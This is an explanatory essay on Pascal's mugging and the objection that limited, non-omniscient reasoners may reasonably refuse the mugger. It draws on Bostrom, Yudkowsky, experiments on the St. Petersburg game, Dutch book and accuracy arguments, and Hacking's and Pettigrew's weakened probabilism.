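# Pascal's Mugging and Logical Omniscience: Must a Limited Agent Act on a Claim It Has Not Considered?

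## What does the mugger ask, and what is the objection from limited reasoning?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when they are uncertain of the outcomes. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so vast that even a minute chance that he is sincere seems to make paying the better option. The name alludes to the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued in his wager that the prospect of an infinite reward gives everyone reason to bet on God. Some of the standard replies to the wager do not apply to the mugging, because the mugger's stakes are finite. People usually think one should keep the money, but the most familiar rule for choosing under uncertainty appears to recommend handing it over.

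The objection from limited reasoning is that people who refuse to pay the mugger are not irrational, because they never worked out that paying was the better bet, and only a perfect reasoner could work out everything of that kind. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the mugger offers and on what a perfect reasoner would know.

### From an ordinary bet to the mugger's offer

A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow, and a colleague offers her £30 if it does, in exchange for £10 now. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies her credence in each outcome by its value to her and adds up the results. For sums this small, we can measure value in pounds. Taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = 12, and declining leaves her with 10, so she should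 take it. If her credence in rain were 0.3, the bet would be worth only 9 and she should decline.

Only the product of probability and value matters here. A one-in-a-hundred chance of £1,200 also comes to 12, so on this reckoning it is as good as the bet on rain. A long shot can always match a likelier bet if its prize is large enough.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the best-known version of the mugging, is a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet tonight, the mugger will bring him ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, which at those odds would be worth twice what is in the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably replies that the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres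 than 100. Because his credence falls as the promise grows, the deal is still a bad one.

The mugger then changes the currency. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" with the power to grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal has already admitted that he values days of happy life in strict proportion to their number, with no upper limit, no aversion to risk and no discount for delay. (A low enough ceiling on his scale of value would block what follows.) Pressed for figures, he gives a credence of one in a quadrillion that the powers are real, and one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Both men treat the wallet as worth one happy day, which they call 1 Util. A promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would therefore be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

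10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

Pascal would give up 1 Util for an expected gain of 100, which leaves a surplus of 99. He says he can find no flaw in the mathematics. He raises a last worry about the paradoxes of infinity, but hands over the wallet after the mugger points out that nothing in the offer is infinite.

In the dialogue, Pascal commits himself to a credence that covers *any* promise before he hears how big the promise is. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) rewrites the scene with a warier Pascal, who refuses to name odds until he knows the reward and then offers a formula. For a promise of *x* days of bliss, his credence that the mugger will deliver is 1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)). This starts at about one in a billion and, once the promise is large, falls roughly in proportion as the promise grows, so the expected gain never reaches a millionth of a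 day. To be safe from a single promise of this kind, Pascal needs a credence that falls at least as fast as the reward rises, but it is hard to say why his credences should have that shape. When the mugger enlarges the offer by bringing in colleagues who will each promise the same again, Pascal switches to a steeper formula and has to admit that his only reason for it is to avoid the result.

There is also an argument that credences should *not* fall that fast. It goes back to the blog post that named the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, the stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the simulation we live in to create and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The four arrows are in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows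 repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows already give a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high.

Yudkowsky's worry concerned Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. It gives every hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and each additional binary digit halves that probability. The time and memory the program needs to run do not count. A hypothesis about 3^^^^3 people is therefore only slightly more complex than one about 3^^^3 people, since its description has just one more arrow. If the extra arrow adds ten binary digits, the probability drops by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of lives at stake grows by a factor too large to write out. According to the entry on the problem at LessWrong,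 a forum on rationality, remote, high-stakes scenarios will dominate the decisions of an agent whose utilities can grow much faster than the matching probabilities shrink. Yudkowsky granted that magic powers from outside the simulation are a complicated hypothesis with a tiny probability, but that probability is still far too large to offset 3^^^^3.

Replying that the stranger might just as easily kill those people *because* the agent paid does not help much. The two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal, and an agent that calculated them would have no particular reason to find them equal. Any difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

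Yudkowsky then contrasted people with machines. "You or I would probably wave off the whole matter with a laugh", he wrote, and keep planning for the ordinary world, in which the mugger is a philosopher after a quick profit. A program built to assess complexities and probabilities would instead compute the answer and act on it. This contrast suggests the objection that people may be justified in dismissing the mugger without calculating, because they cannot calculate everything.

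### The objection from limited reasoning

The objection appears in forum discussions of the mugging, mostly in passing, so its best version has to be constructed. According to expected utility theory, a person's credences and values together determine what she should do, whether or not she has noticed. Somebody with the credences and values of Bostrom's Pascal is therefore committed to paying. But this commitment is a consequence of her attitudes, and everyone has attitudes whose consequences they have never worked out. An agent who had worked out all of them would know that she was committed to paying, but no human being could do that, even by trying harder. It seems unfair to call people irrational for missing a standard that nobody can meet. According to the objection, people who refuse the mugger have never done the calculation that favours paying him, and they act sensibly on the thinking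 they have done.

This objection is strong against muggings that nobody has voiced. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue points out that any reader could imagine that the next person they meet is silently making the same offer, and should then give that person their wallet. Such possibilities are endless, so nobody could weigh them all, and few would accuse people of bad reasoning for walking past strangers without offering them money. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post concluded that a mind with limited resources could reasonably decide in advance how much time to spend considering whether the world is a simulation.

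The mugger, however, has told the agent the claim. To judge how much of the objection still holds, we need to specify exactly which idealisation it is directed against.

### What a logically omniscient agent knows

A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical truth, and her credences respect every logical relation between claims. If one claim entails another, she is at least as confident of the second as of the first, and she gives equivalent claims the same credence. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, uses a definition on which the agent gives credence 1 to all necessary truths, including those of mathematics. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe the agent as able to carry out every relevant computation and settle every relevant logical or mathematical claim. They call this assumption unrealistic for bets on remote digits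 of pi, the kind of case that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in the 1960s. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, notes that requiring logical omniscience conflicts with ordinary judgments about who is rational. The objection to the mugger draws on this complaint, which is a serious one about the theory.

None of these definitions covers ordinary facts about the world. A logically omniscient agent knows the trillionth digit of pi but not whether a fair coin will land heads. Some forum versions of the objection wrongly count knowledge of how bets turn out as part of logical omniscience. An agent with that knowledge would know whether the mugger will deliver, and would pay or refuse accordingly without calculating expected utilities, so there would be no puzzle. The puzzle arises because someone could be perfect at logic and still have a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in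 the mugger's story.

### Three ways of not having the calculation

"She never formed the calculation" can apply to someone who has never conceived of the possibility the mugger describes, someone who has conceived of it but has not done the sum, or someone who has done the sum but is unsure of the logic or mathematics behind it.

Someone who has never conceived that a man in an alley might command the resources of another dimension has a gap in her awareness, the set of possibilities she has thought of. Better logic would not fill it. Whether such men exist is an empirical matter, and she could not settle it by deduction from what she already believes. She could be certain of every logical truth that she can express in her own concepts and still lack this idea. Impossible promises are an exception. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal worries that the mugger may promise him a round square cake, and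 someone who failed to see that such a promise is impossible would have a logical failing. The mugger replies by restricting himself to things that could exist.

The distinction is less clear for an idealised Solomonoff reasoner, which runs through all possible programs in order. It reaches every hypothesis it can represent by computing long enough, so an idea it has not yet considered is also a computation it has not yet done. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post concedes that no bounded reasoner can consider every computation, but adds that considering this one seems reasonable, since the person raising the difficulty had just done so. Likewise, anyone who has heard the mugger describe his powers has already conceived of them.

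A person can also take a possibility into account without having thought of it specifically. Hiller and Hasan distinguish psychologically salient possibilities, which a person has in mind, from decision-theoretically salient ones, which enter her decision, perhaps as unnamed members of a large class to which she has assigned probabilities. A cautious investor, for example, allows for disasters that she could not list. Similarly, someone might have made some allowance for very strange possibilities without ever having imagined an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

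The objection best fits a person who has heard the mugger's claim but has not done the sum. She has a credence in the claim and knows what the reward would be worth to her, but she has not multiplied the two. This is a failure of logical omniscience, since the product follows from what she already has. Schwarz gives the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew that his opponent's bishop could move to the fatal square and how each of his own replies could be met, so he would learn nothing new from an explanation afterwards. Schwarz describes the trouble as "one of access, not ignorance".

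Schwarz also remarks that people in such cases can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts but fail with seven or eight. Bostrom's sum combines only three, the credence, the reward and the price. Multiplying 10⁻¹⁶ by 10¹⁸ means subtracting 16 from 18, and the mugger does the arithmetic aloud while Pascal listens. A listener might not know what "quadrillion" means, or what Knuth's arrows stand for, but a sentence of explanation would supply the meaning. So the listener is no longer in the second person's position once the mugger finishes talking. The step before the sum, arriving at a credence, remains hard. Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is a guess he gives under questioning, and in Yudkowsky's version the exact figure would come from a procedure that no computer can carry out in full. A defender of the objection would do better to base it on this step than on the multiplication.

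Another person has worked out the result but does not trust it. She may suspect an arithmetic error or a hidden fault in the reasoning that led from her values to the figure of 100. Bostrom's Pascal briefly has such doubts when he raises the paradoxes of infinity. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story after the wallet is gone and has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. A logically omniscient agent would not doubt the mathematics, so this person too lacks logical omniscience. Doubt about whether one should maximise expected utility at all is harder to classify, since it may concern what rationality requires more than what follows logically from what.

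According to the objection, people who refuse the mugger never formed the calculation because they are not logically omniscient. That explanation fits only someone who has heard the offer but has not yet multiplied the probability by the payoff. Someone who has never conceived of the possibility has no calculation because they lack the idea. Someone who doubts the result is not logically omniscient, but they have already done the calculation. To defend a refusal by anyone who has listened to the end, the defender needs a different argument, either about what credence a new and outlandish claim deserves or about how far one may distrust one's own reasoning.

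### Why people refuse, and whether they may

The objection also mixes an explanatory question, why people refuse the mugger, with a normative one, whether they may refuse given what they believe and value. Evidence about how people think bears directly on the first question, but answering the second requires a standard of rationality and a reason to accept it.

Explaining why someone acted is different from showing that the act was justified. The chess player's limited powers fully explain his blunder, but it was still a blunder. A woman might refuse the mugger out of a habit of ignoring men in alleys, without ever thinking about probabilities, and her refusal might still be entirely justified on grounds she has never considered. To conclude that people were right to refuse, or even that they were not irrational, because they never did the calculation, we need a further premise. Roughly,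 it is that a person is not irrational for ignoring a consequence she could not reasonably have been expected to draw. This is plausible when the consequence is the trillionth digit of pi, but much less plausible when it is the result of a multiplication that someone has just done for her.

The objection does not explain why Yudkowsky, who named the problem, would refuse to pay. He had conceived of the possibility and worked through why the expected utility favours paying. He still would not have given up the five dollars, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. He took his resistance as a sign that he was applying some criterion he could not yet state, and wondered whether it was an instinct against arguments that anyone could make, or a habit of ignoring very small probabilities.

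## Do people refuse because they never made the calculation?

A missing calculation cannot explain Yudkowsky's refusal, but it might explain most people's. Read as a claim about why people refuse, the objection from limited reasoning can be tested. If people keep their wallets because they have never multiplied the probability by the reward, more of them should pay once someone shows them the multiplication and they accept each step.

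### Testing the explanation

A fair test would need two groups who hear the same offer. The experimenter would ask everyone how likely they think the mugger is to deliver and how much the reward would be worth to them, and keep only those whose answers give paying the higher expected value. She would then show one group the calculation. If people refuse because they never made it, that group should pay noticeably more often than the other. If both groups refuse equally often, showing people the calculation doesn't change how often they pay. Some might still have refused at first because they hadn't made the calculation, then found another reason to refuse once they saw it.

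Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or even a survey that asks ordinary people about Pascal's mugging or a comparably tiny chance of a vast benefit. We have only testimony from people who know the argument. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* repeats Bostrom's calculation with different figures, then says that the mugging does not persuade us "even at our most rational". Hiller and Hasan also know the calculation, and they defend keeping the wallet without giving up classical decision theory, using a "many muggers" reply modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager.

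This is weak evidence about people in general. Most people who write about the mugging do so because paying strikes them as absurd, and someone who found the calculation convincing would see no puzzle to write about. The writers are also few and unusually fond of argument, and they are reporting what they would do in a hypothetical case. Their testimony is enough to refute the claim that *everyone* who refuses does so because they never made the calculation, but it is little help in estimating how often that is the reason.

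### Bids for a game with a rare jackpot

The closest experiments concern the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli devised in 1713. In the usual version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The expected payoff is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

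which grows without limit, so a player who cared only about expected money would give any price for a ticket. Experimenters can also cap the game. If it stops after at most ten tosses, with a top prize of $1,024, the expected payoff is $6. As in the mugging, some of the value lies in outcomes that hardly ever happen, but here the experimenter can state the odds and actually pay.

People bid very little for this game. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Hayden and Platt, 2009), 20 students at Duke University bid real money, which they had received a week earlier so that it would feel like their own. Their median bid was $1.75. Among 220 people who made hypothetical bids, the median was $1.50. All 20 students correctly stated the probabilities of the prizes from $1 to $64, so they had what they needed for the calculation, although some may never have added up the terms.

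The bidders' comments are better evidence of whether they had made the calculation. One person settled on $2 after flipping a coin for half a minute, because it was "quicker than figuring the math", which is the kind of case the objection describes. Another wrote that a completely rational person would pay anything, since the expected utility is infinite, but still bid $1.50 out of aversion to risk or loss. Hayden and Platt collected 254 comments and put 13 in the same group as the coin-flipper's. By far the largest group, with 105 comments, referred to the chance of particular outcomes, such as breaking even. These people had thought about probabilities, but they were asking a different question from the one expected value answers.

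Hayden and Platt suggest that people bid roughly the median payoff of a single game, which lies between $1 and $2. This fits the capped games, where the median bid stayed at $1.50 or $2 as the top prize rose from $8 to $32,768 and the expected payoff rose from $2.50 to $8.50.

Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, came close to testing whether people would bid more if they had worked out the expected payoff. He held auctions in lecture halls in Hannover, where economics students bid their own money for a game with a top prize of €250, €1,000 or €10,000, or with no stated limit. The median bids all lay between €1.50 and about €2. While waiting for the result, the students took a short quiz that asked, among other things, for the game's expected payoff. If the objection is right, students who could work this out should have bid more, but he found no significant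 correlation between quiz answers and bids. However, the quiz came after the bidding, so a correct answer shows only that a student could do the sum, not that they had done it before bidding. With a few dozen students in each group, he could also have missed a modest effect.

Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, collected hypothetical bids from students and from specialists in statistics, economics and management science. Both groups bid in line with the same shortcut, offering the prize for the second toss, which is when the first head comes on average. If people bid little because they do not know how to calculate an expected value, the specialists should have bid more. But the specialists may have had other reasons for caution, such as knowing that no one could pay every possible prize in the uncapped game.

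A simpler design avoids that difficulty. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, offered 30 people in Magdeburg nine capped games, each priced at 25 cents less than its expected payoff. The participants used their own money and had a table of the odds and prizes in front of them. While 87% accepted the shortest game, which cost €0.75, only 17% accepted the longest, which cost €8.75. Anyone who did the sums and cared only about expected money would have accepted all nine, but 26 of the 30 turned down at least one. However, because the discount was fixed, the expected profit fell from a third of the price in the shortest game to less than 3% in the longest, while the risk grew. In the longest game, a player had only about one chance in eight of coming out ahead. Someone who had done the sums correctly might still have decided that an expected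 profit of 25 cents wasn't worth the risk.

None of these experimenters showed people the calculation and then asked them again, so the prediction remains untested. Still, the evidence suggests that failure to calculate explains at most part of people's refusal. Many people do not calculate expected values, but those most able to do so seem to bid about as little as everyone else.

### Other reasons to refuse

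Students may have bid low because they doubted that a lecturer would hand over €10,000. Neugebauer tried to reassure them by showing them a bag of money, but a commenter on *Ignoring Small Chances*, an Overcoming Bias post about his results, thought the bag would not have convinced anyone. However, in Neugebauer's other experiments, bids had stopped rising by the time the top prize reached €32, which a lecturer can afford.

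Doubt plays a much larger part in the mugging, and Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ already includes some of it. Disbelief justifies a refusal on expected-utility grounds only if the credence falls below 10⁻¹⁸, where a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth less than the wallet. A person that sceptical has not overlooked a calculation in favour of paying, because her figures favour refusing. An experimenter could separate the two explanations in an ordinary lottery by placing the prize with a trusted third party. If disbelief is the cause, more people should then play, even without an explanation of expected value.

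Neugebauer favours the explanation that people round small chances to zero. He surveyed 361 people, mostly students, at a university restaurant in Hannover, and showed them every prize and its probability. As the top prize rose from €10 to €16 and then €32, the median offer rose from €1 to €2 and then €3, but it stayed at €3 for top prizes of up to €1,000. In auctions with 232 students in Granada, the median bids were between €1.50 and €2 for every top prize from €32 to €1,024. He concludes that people treat chances smaller than 1 in 32 as zero, a threshold Nicholas Bernoulli proposed in 1732.

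The restaurant figures are only what people said they would pay. Of the 99 who named €5 or more, 19 bought the game when the researchers offered it at €5. Each comparison between two top prizes also had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small difference. To address this, Neugebauer combines several comparisons, but he treats them as independent even though they share a group of participants.

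*Ignoring Small Chances* suggests that the same results may come from "analysis complexity", meaning that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once. Of the rival explanations, this is the closest to the objection from limited reasoning. One could test it by offering a single prize at odds of 1 in 64, so that there is nothing to add up. If complexity keeps bids low, people should value that bet at close to its expected payoff. But then complexity would do little to explain why people refuse the mugger, whose offer also has only one prize.

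Someone who rounds 10⁻¹⁶ down to zero can follow the mugger's arithmetic and still refuse, however large the prize. We could test whether she really rounds by offering her the other side of the bet. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a man who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. He should agree to roll a twenty-sided die if he wins a penny on 19 of the faces and pays a ruinous sum on the twentieth. Most people would surely decline. The historian Edward Gibbon made a similar point against treating 1 in 10,000 as zero. He asked whether we would feel easy if a victim for immediate death were chosen by drawing one of 10,000 tickets, and our name were on one of them. Neugebauer himself expects people who sell the game to have a different threshold from people who buy it. If people ignore remote prizes but take remote disasters seriously, rounding would explain a refusal of Bostrom's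 mugger, who promises a reward, better than a refusal of Yudkowsky's, who threatens to kill.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each additional ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. This is still the textbook solution to the St. Petersburg paradox, but it does not fit the bids in Hayden and Platt's experiment well. They varied the smallest prize from one cent to $4. On Bernoulli's account, people should have bid a larger multiple of the smallest prize in the one-cent game, because its prizes are too small to lose much of their value, but they bid about the same multiple each time. They should also have offered less per game when they could play many times, but they offered more.

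Bostrom's Pascal values happy days in strict proportion to their number, but real people may not, and this could explain why they refuse the mugger. A survey could ask them to choose between a million happy days for certain and an even chance of ten million. Those who take the certain million may care less and less about additional days, or may dislike risk. Either way, their preferences differ from Pascal's, so his calculation does not show that they should pay. If nearly all the refusals came from people like this, few would remain for a missing calculation to explain.

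Some people may refuse because they suspect they are being exploited. One person offered nothing for the St. Petersburg game, "suspecting a trick". This suspicion is about the payer's motives rather than his ability to pay, and a man who stops strangers in an alley gives them reason for it. If it explains the refusals, people should be more willing to accept a bet at the same odds from a machine that gains nothing when they lose, whereas it should make no difference who offers the bet if they refuse because they never made the calculation. A listener may also suspect the argument itself, but whether that is justified is a separate question.

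Experience may also matter. Neugebauer cites the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and collaborators (2004), who found that people who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly do not bet on a rare event they have never seen. Nobody has seen a mugger produce a quadrillion happy days, and a person who judges an offer by thinking of a few likely outcomes would also leave that one out.

### From the laboratory to the alley

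The probabilities in these experiments are far larger than the one in Pascal's mugging. The rarest prize in the games that Cox and colleagues offered had a probability of 1 in 512, and the rarest in Hayden and Platt's capped games came up about once in 33,000 plays. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is roughly the chance of 53 tails in a row, and it is about 300 billion times smaller than 1 in 33,000. Even a chance of 1 in 100, which counts as small in a laboratory, is 100 trillion times larger than Pascal's.

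People who ignore a chance of 1 in 64 might not ignore one of 1 in 10 quadrillion, because the two cases also differ in how much there is to lose by ignoring it. In a St. Petersburg game capped at €1,024, each prize adds 50 cents to the expected payoff, except the top one, which adds €1. Someone who disregards all the prizes above €32 therefore gives up an expected €3. In Bostrom's dialogue, a single remote outcome has an expected value of 100 times the price. None of these games shows how people respond when one tiny probability outweighs everything else in the decision.

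Participants in the coin games also received the odds or could work them out by halving. The mugger's listener has to estimate the probability of his story herself before she can multiply it by the payoff, and coin games can't show how well people do that.

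## Why does decision theory demand logical omniscience, and can the demand be weakened?

Even if a missing calculation explained most refusals to pay the mugger, it would excuse them only if a rational person may leave that calculation undone. On the standard theory of credence she may not, because her credences should already be the ones she would have after working out everything that follows from them. This requirement follows from a few modest-looking rules, and anyone who wants to relax it has to show where the arguments for those rules go wrong.

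### Where the demand comes from

On the standard theory, a rational person's credences are probabilities. Pettigrew states this as three rules. She gives credence 1 to every logical truth and credence 0 to every logical falsehood, and her credence in "A or B" equals her credence in A plus her credence in B, minus her credence in "A and B". (The subtraction stops her from counting the overlap twice.)

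The first rule already asks for certainty of every logical truth, however long or obscure. It takes a few lines to derive the further demand that nobody should be more confident in a claim than in something it entails. Suppose A entails B. Then "B or not-A" is a logical truth, so its credence is 1. Writing c for the person's credence, the rule for "or" gives

1 = c(B) + c(not-A) − c(B and not-A)

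The rules also make c(not-A) equal to 1 − c(A). Substituting this and rearranging gives

c(B) = c(A) + c(B and not-A)

A credence cannot be negative, so c(B) is at least as high as c(A). Bostrom's Pascal follows this rule, since he is more confident that the mugger has the powers than that the mugger has them and will keep his promises.

The demand is harmless in the simplest applications of decision theory. Pettigrew gives the example of someone investigating whether a coin is biased, with two hypotheses about the chance of heads and a record of twenty tosses. Anyone who understands the set-up can see that heads on the first two tosses entails heads on the first, and it seems fair to expect her credences to reflect that. The demand becomes a problem when the logical relations are harder to see.

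### Losing bets and inaccurate credences

The older of the two main arguments for the rules comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. They argued that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by her own credences but together lose her money however things turn out. The argument needs a premise connecting credences with bets, which is that someone with credence *p* in a claim should be willing to buy a bet that returns *S* if the claim is true and nothing if it is false for any price below *p* × *S*, and to sell it for any price above that. If she is 70% confident of rain, for example, she should be willing to pay anything below £7 for a bet that returns £10 if it rains, and to sell that bet for anything above £7.

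Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 that tomorrow will be wet and windy, but only 0.4 that it will be wet. A bookmaker sells her a £10 bet on "wet and windy" for £5.90 and buys a £10 bet on "wet" from her for £4.10. Both are good deals by her own credences, but together they leave her £1.80 down at the start. If the day is wet and windy, she collects £10 on one bet and pays out £10 on the other. If it is dry, neither bet pays. She loses £1.80 in both cases. If it is wet but calm, she pays out £10 and collects nothing, so she loses £11.80.

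The philosopher James Joyce published a parallel argument in 1998 that leaves money out. It measures how far credences are from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. One common measure squares the gap between each credence and the truth and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. We can compare the woman with someone who has a credence of 0.5 in each of the two claims:

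| Tomorrow's weather | Her result on the two bets | Inaccuracy of 0.6 and 0.4 | Inaccuracy of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and windy | −£1.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Wet but calm | −£11.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Dry | −£1.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The second person's credences are closer to the truth in every row, and the woman could have worked this out before knowing the weather. Joyce argues that credences are irrational if some alternative is more accurate in every possible case. The result does not depend on using the squared gap to measure inaccuracy. Pettigrew allows a family of measures, and under each of them a person expects her own credence in a claim to be more accurate than any other. For every measure in this family, theorems by de Finetti and by Joel Predd and colleagues together show that some alternative is more accurate than a person's credences in every case exactly when a bookmaker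 can exploit those credences.

The table leaves out a fourth combination, in which "wet and windy" is true and "wet" is false, because it is logically impossible. In that case the woman would make £8.20, and her credences would have an inaccuracy of 0.32 against 0.50 for the alternative. If we included it, she would not be sure to lose, and no other credences would always be more accurate than hers. Both arguments therefore depend on which possibilities we count. This is easy to decide here, since a wet and windy day is obviously wet, but in other cases an agent would need to do a great deal of logic to know which rows to leave out.

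### Savage's digit of pi

In 1967, Savage described a person betting on a remote digit of pi. He complained that, to comply fully with decision theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking quotes this complaint in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reply published the same year.

Suppose the bet concerns the trillionth digit of pi, and she gives a credence of 1/10 to each of the ten possibilities. The theory forbids this, even though it looks sensible. The definition of pi settles what the digit is, so the same one of the ten claims is true in every possible world, and the other nine are always false. She should therefore give credence 1 to the right digit and 0 to the rest. If she doesn't, a bookmaker who has done the computation can charge her 90p for a bet that pays £10 on one of the wrong digits, and she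 will lose the 90p in every possible world.

The problem also arises with small computations. Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables, which list every combination of truth and falsehood for the parts. A tutor asks her about Peirce's law, the formula (((p → q) → p) → p), where the arrow means "if … then". This is a logical truth with a truth table of only four rows. She understands the formula, and she surely isn't irrational to be unsure of it when she starts on the first row, or to grow more confident as each row comes out true. By the first rule, however, she should have been certain before she started the table.

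Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objects that the theory treats logical ignorance differently from factual ignorance. Under the theory, someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is uninformed, but someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) is irrational. Garber calls this asymmetry absurd on its face. Someone defending an agent who refuses the mugger can make the same complaint, since the result of an expected-utility calculation is also a logical fact. Some philosophers nevertheless keep the demand for logical omniscience as a standard for ideal agents, while Hacking weakened it.

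### Possibilities that a person has not ruled out

Hacking separates three kinds of case in which a person lacks a piece of logical or mathematical knowledge. She may know an algorithm, a step-by-step method for finding the answer, but find it too much work to use, as with the digit of pi. There may be an algorithm she does not know, as when someone remembers only that pi is about 3.14. Or there may be no algorithm. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. Savage's complaint about the work of computing covers only the first case. If we changed the theory only to account for that work, we would still have nothing useful to say to people in the other two.

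The Dutch book argument supports the full set of rules only if we judge a person's bets over logically possible worlds and no others. (A world is a complete way for things to be, like a row of a truth table with a column for every claim.) Hacking's own solution is to replace logical possibility with personal possibility. A world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out, whether or not it is logically possible. The person betting on pi still has ten personally possible digits. A bet on the wrong digit wins in some of the worlds she has not ruled out, so a credence of 1/10 in each digit is no longer a fault.

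This works only if people do not automatically rule out everything that conflicts with what they know. Hacking therefore uses "know" in a sense he associates with examiners, who give no marks for an answer the candidate failed to produce, even if she knew everything she needed to work it out. In this sense, someone can know that *p* and that if *p* then *q* without knowing that *q*, because she has never put the two together. If we said that she knew *q* because it follows from what she knew, we would reintroduce logical omniscience through the definition of knowledge.

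Hacking also revises the Dutch book test. In his version, you fail only if someone who knows no more than you do could place bets with you and be sure of winning. The bookmaker who has computed the trillionth digit can be sure of winning, but only because he knows something his customer doesn't, like a man who takes bets on a coin after looking under the cup.

Some people still count as irrational under the revised test. The customer would if she gave each of the ten digits a credence of 0.12 while knowing that exactly one of them is right. A bookmaker who hasn't computed which digit is right could sell her a £10 bet on each digit for £1.19. He would take £11.90 and pay out £10 on whichever bet wins, so she would lose £1.90, which she had enough information to foresee.

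### The weaker rule

Hacking stated his idea in terms of Dutch books. Pettigrew extends it to the accuracy argument and asks more generally which worlds matter when we call a choice irrational because another option would have been better in all of them.

On Pettigrew's rough account, being rational means doing as well as you can with limited resources, judged from your own limited point of view. A choice is therefore irrational if an alternative is better in every world that is personally possible for you, because then you can tell from your own point of view that the alternative is better. If only the actual world counted, everyone who made a sensible bet and lost would be irrational. Counting every world that is possible in the strictest sense, given what things really are, would also condemn people for what they couldn't know. Pettigrew's example is the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael,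 who later took the name Kwame Ture. There is no possible world in which Carmichael was a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and Ture was not. Someone who has never heard about the change of name cannot know this, and we would not call her irrational for allowing that one might have been Baker's protégé and the other not. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat a person who has not yet done enough logic more harshly.

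Hacking came to identify personal possibilities with what is possible given everything a person knows. Pettigrew defines them as the worlds that a person's experience, reasoning or other mental activity has not ruled out, so he doesn't have to say what knowledge is, or whether people have all-or-nothing beliefs as well as credences. He also takes no position on what an impossible world is. He requires only that each world make every claim in which the person has a credence either true or false.

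If we run the two arguments over personally possible worlds, they support a weaker rule, which he calls Personal Probabilism. Under this rule, a person's credences should be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds she has not ruled out, where the weights add up to 1. For example, suppose someone has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

At first she has not looked at how the sentences are built, so she doesn't know that C is related to the other two. As far as she can tell, each of the three can be true or false independently of the others. She therefore has eight personally possible worlds, and any three credences are a weighted average of the sentences' truth values in those worlds. She could have a credence of 2/3 in B and 1/2 in C without being irrational, even though B entails C.

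Then she notices that C is "A or B". This rules out the four worlds in which C has the wrong truth value. In the four that remain, "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of A and B is true, so her credence in it can no longer be lower than her credence in either part or higher than the sum of the two. Credences of 2/3 in B and 1/2 in "A or B" now expose her to the same trap as the woman betting on the weather.

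Credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B" satisfy these conditions. The weights that produce them are as follows:

| World | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | true | true | true |
| Only A true | 1/12 | true | false | true |
| Only B true | 6/12 | false | true | true |
| Neither true | 3/12 | false | false | false |

The worlds in which A is true have a total weight of 3/12, or 1/4. The total is 8/12 for B and 9/12 for "A or B".

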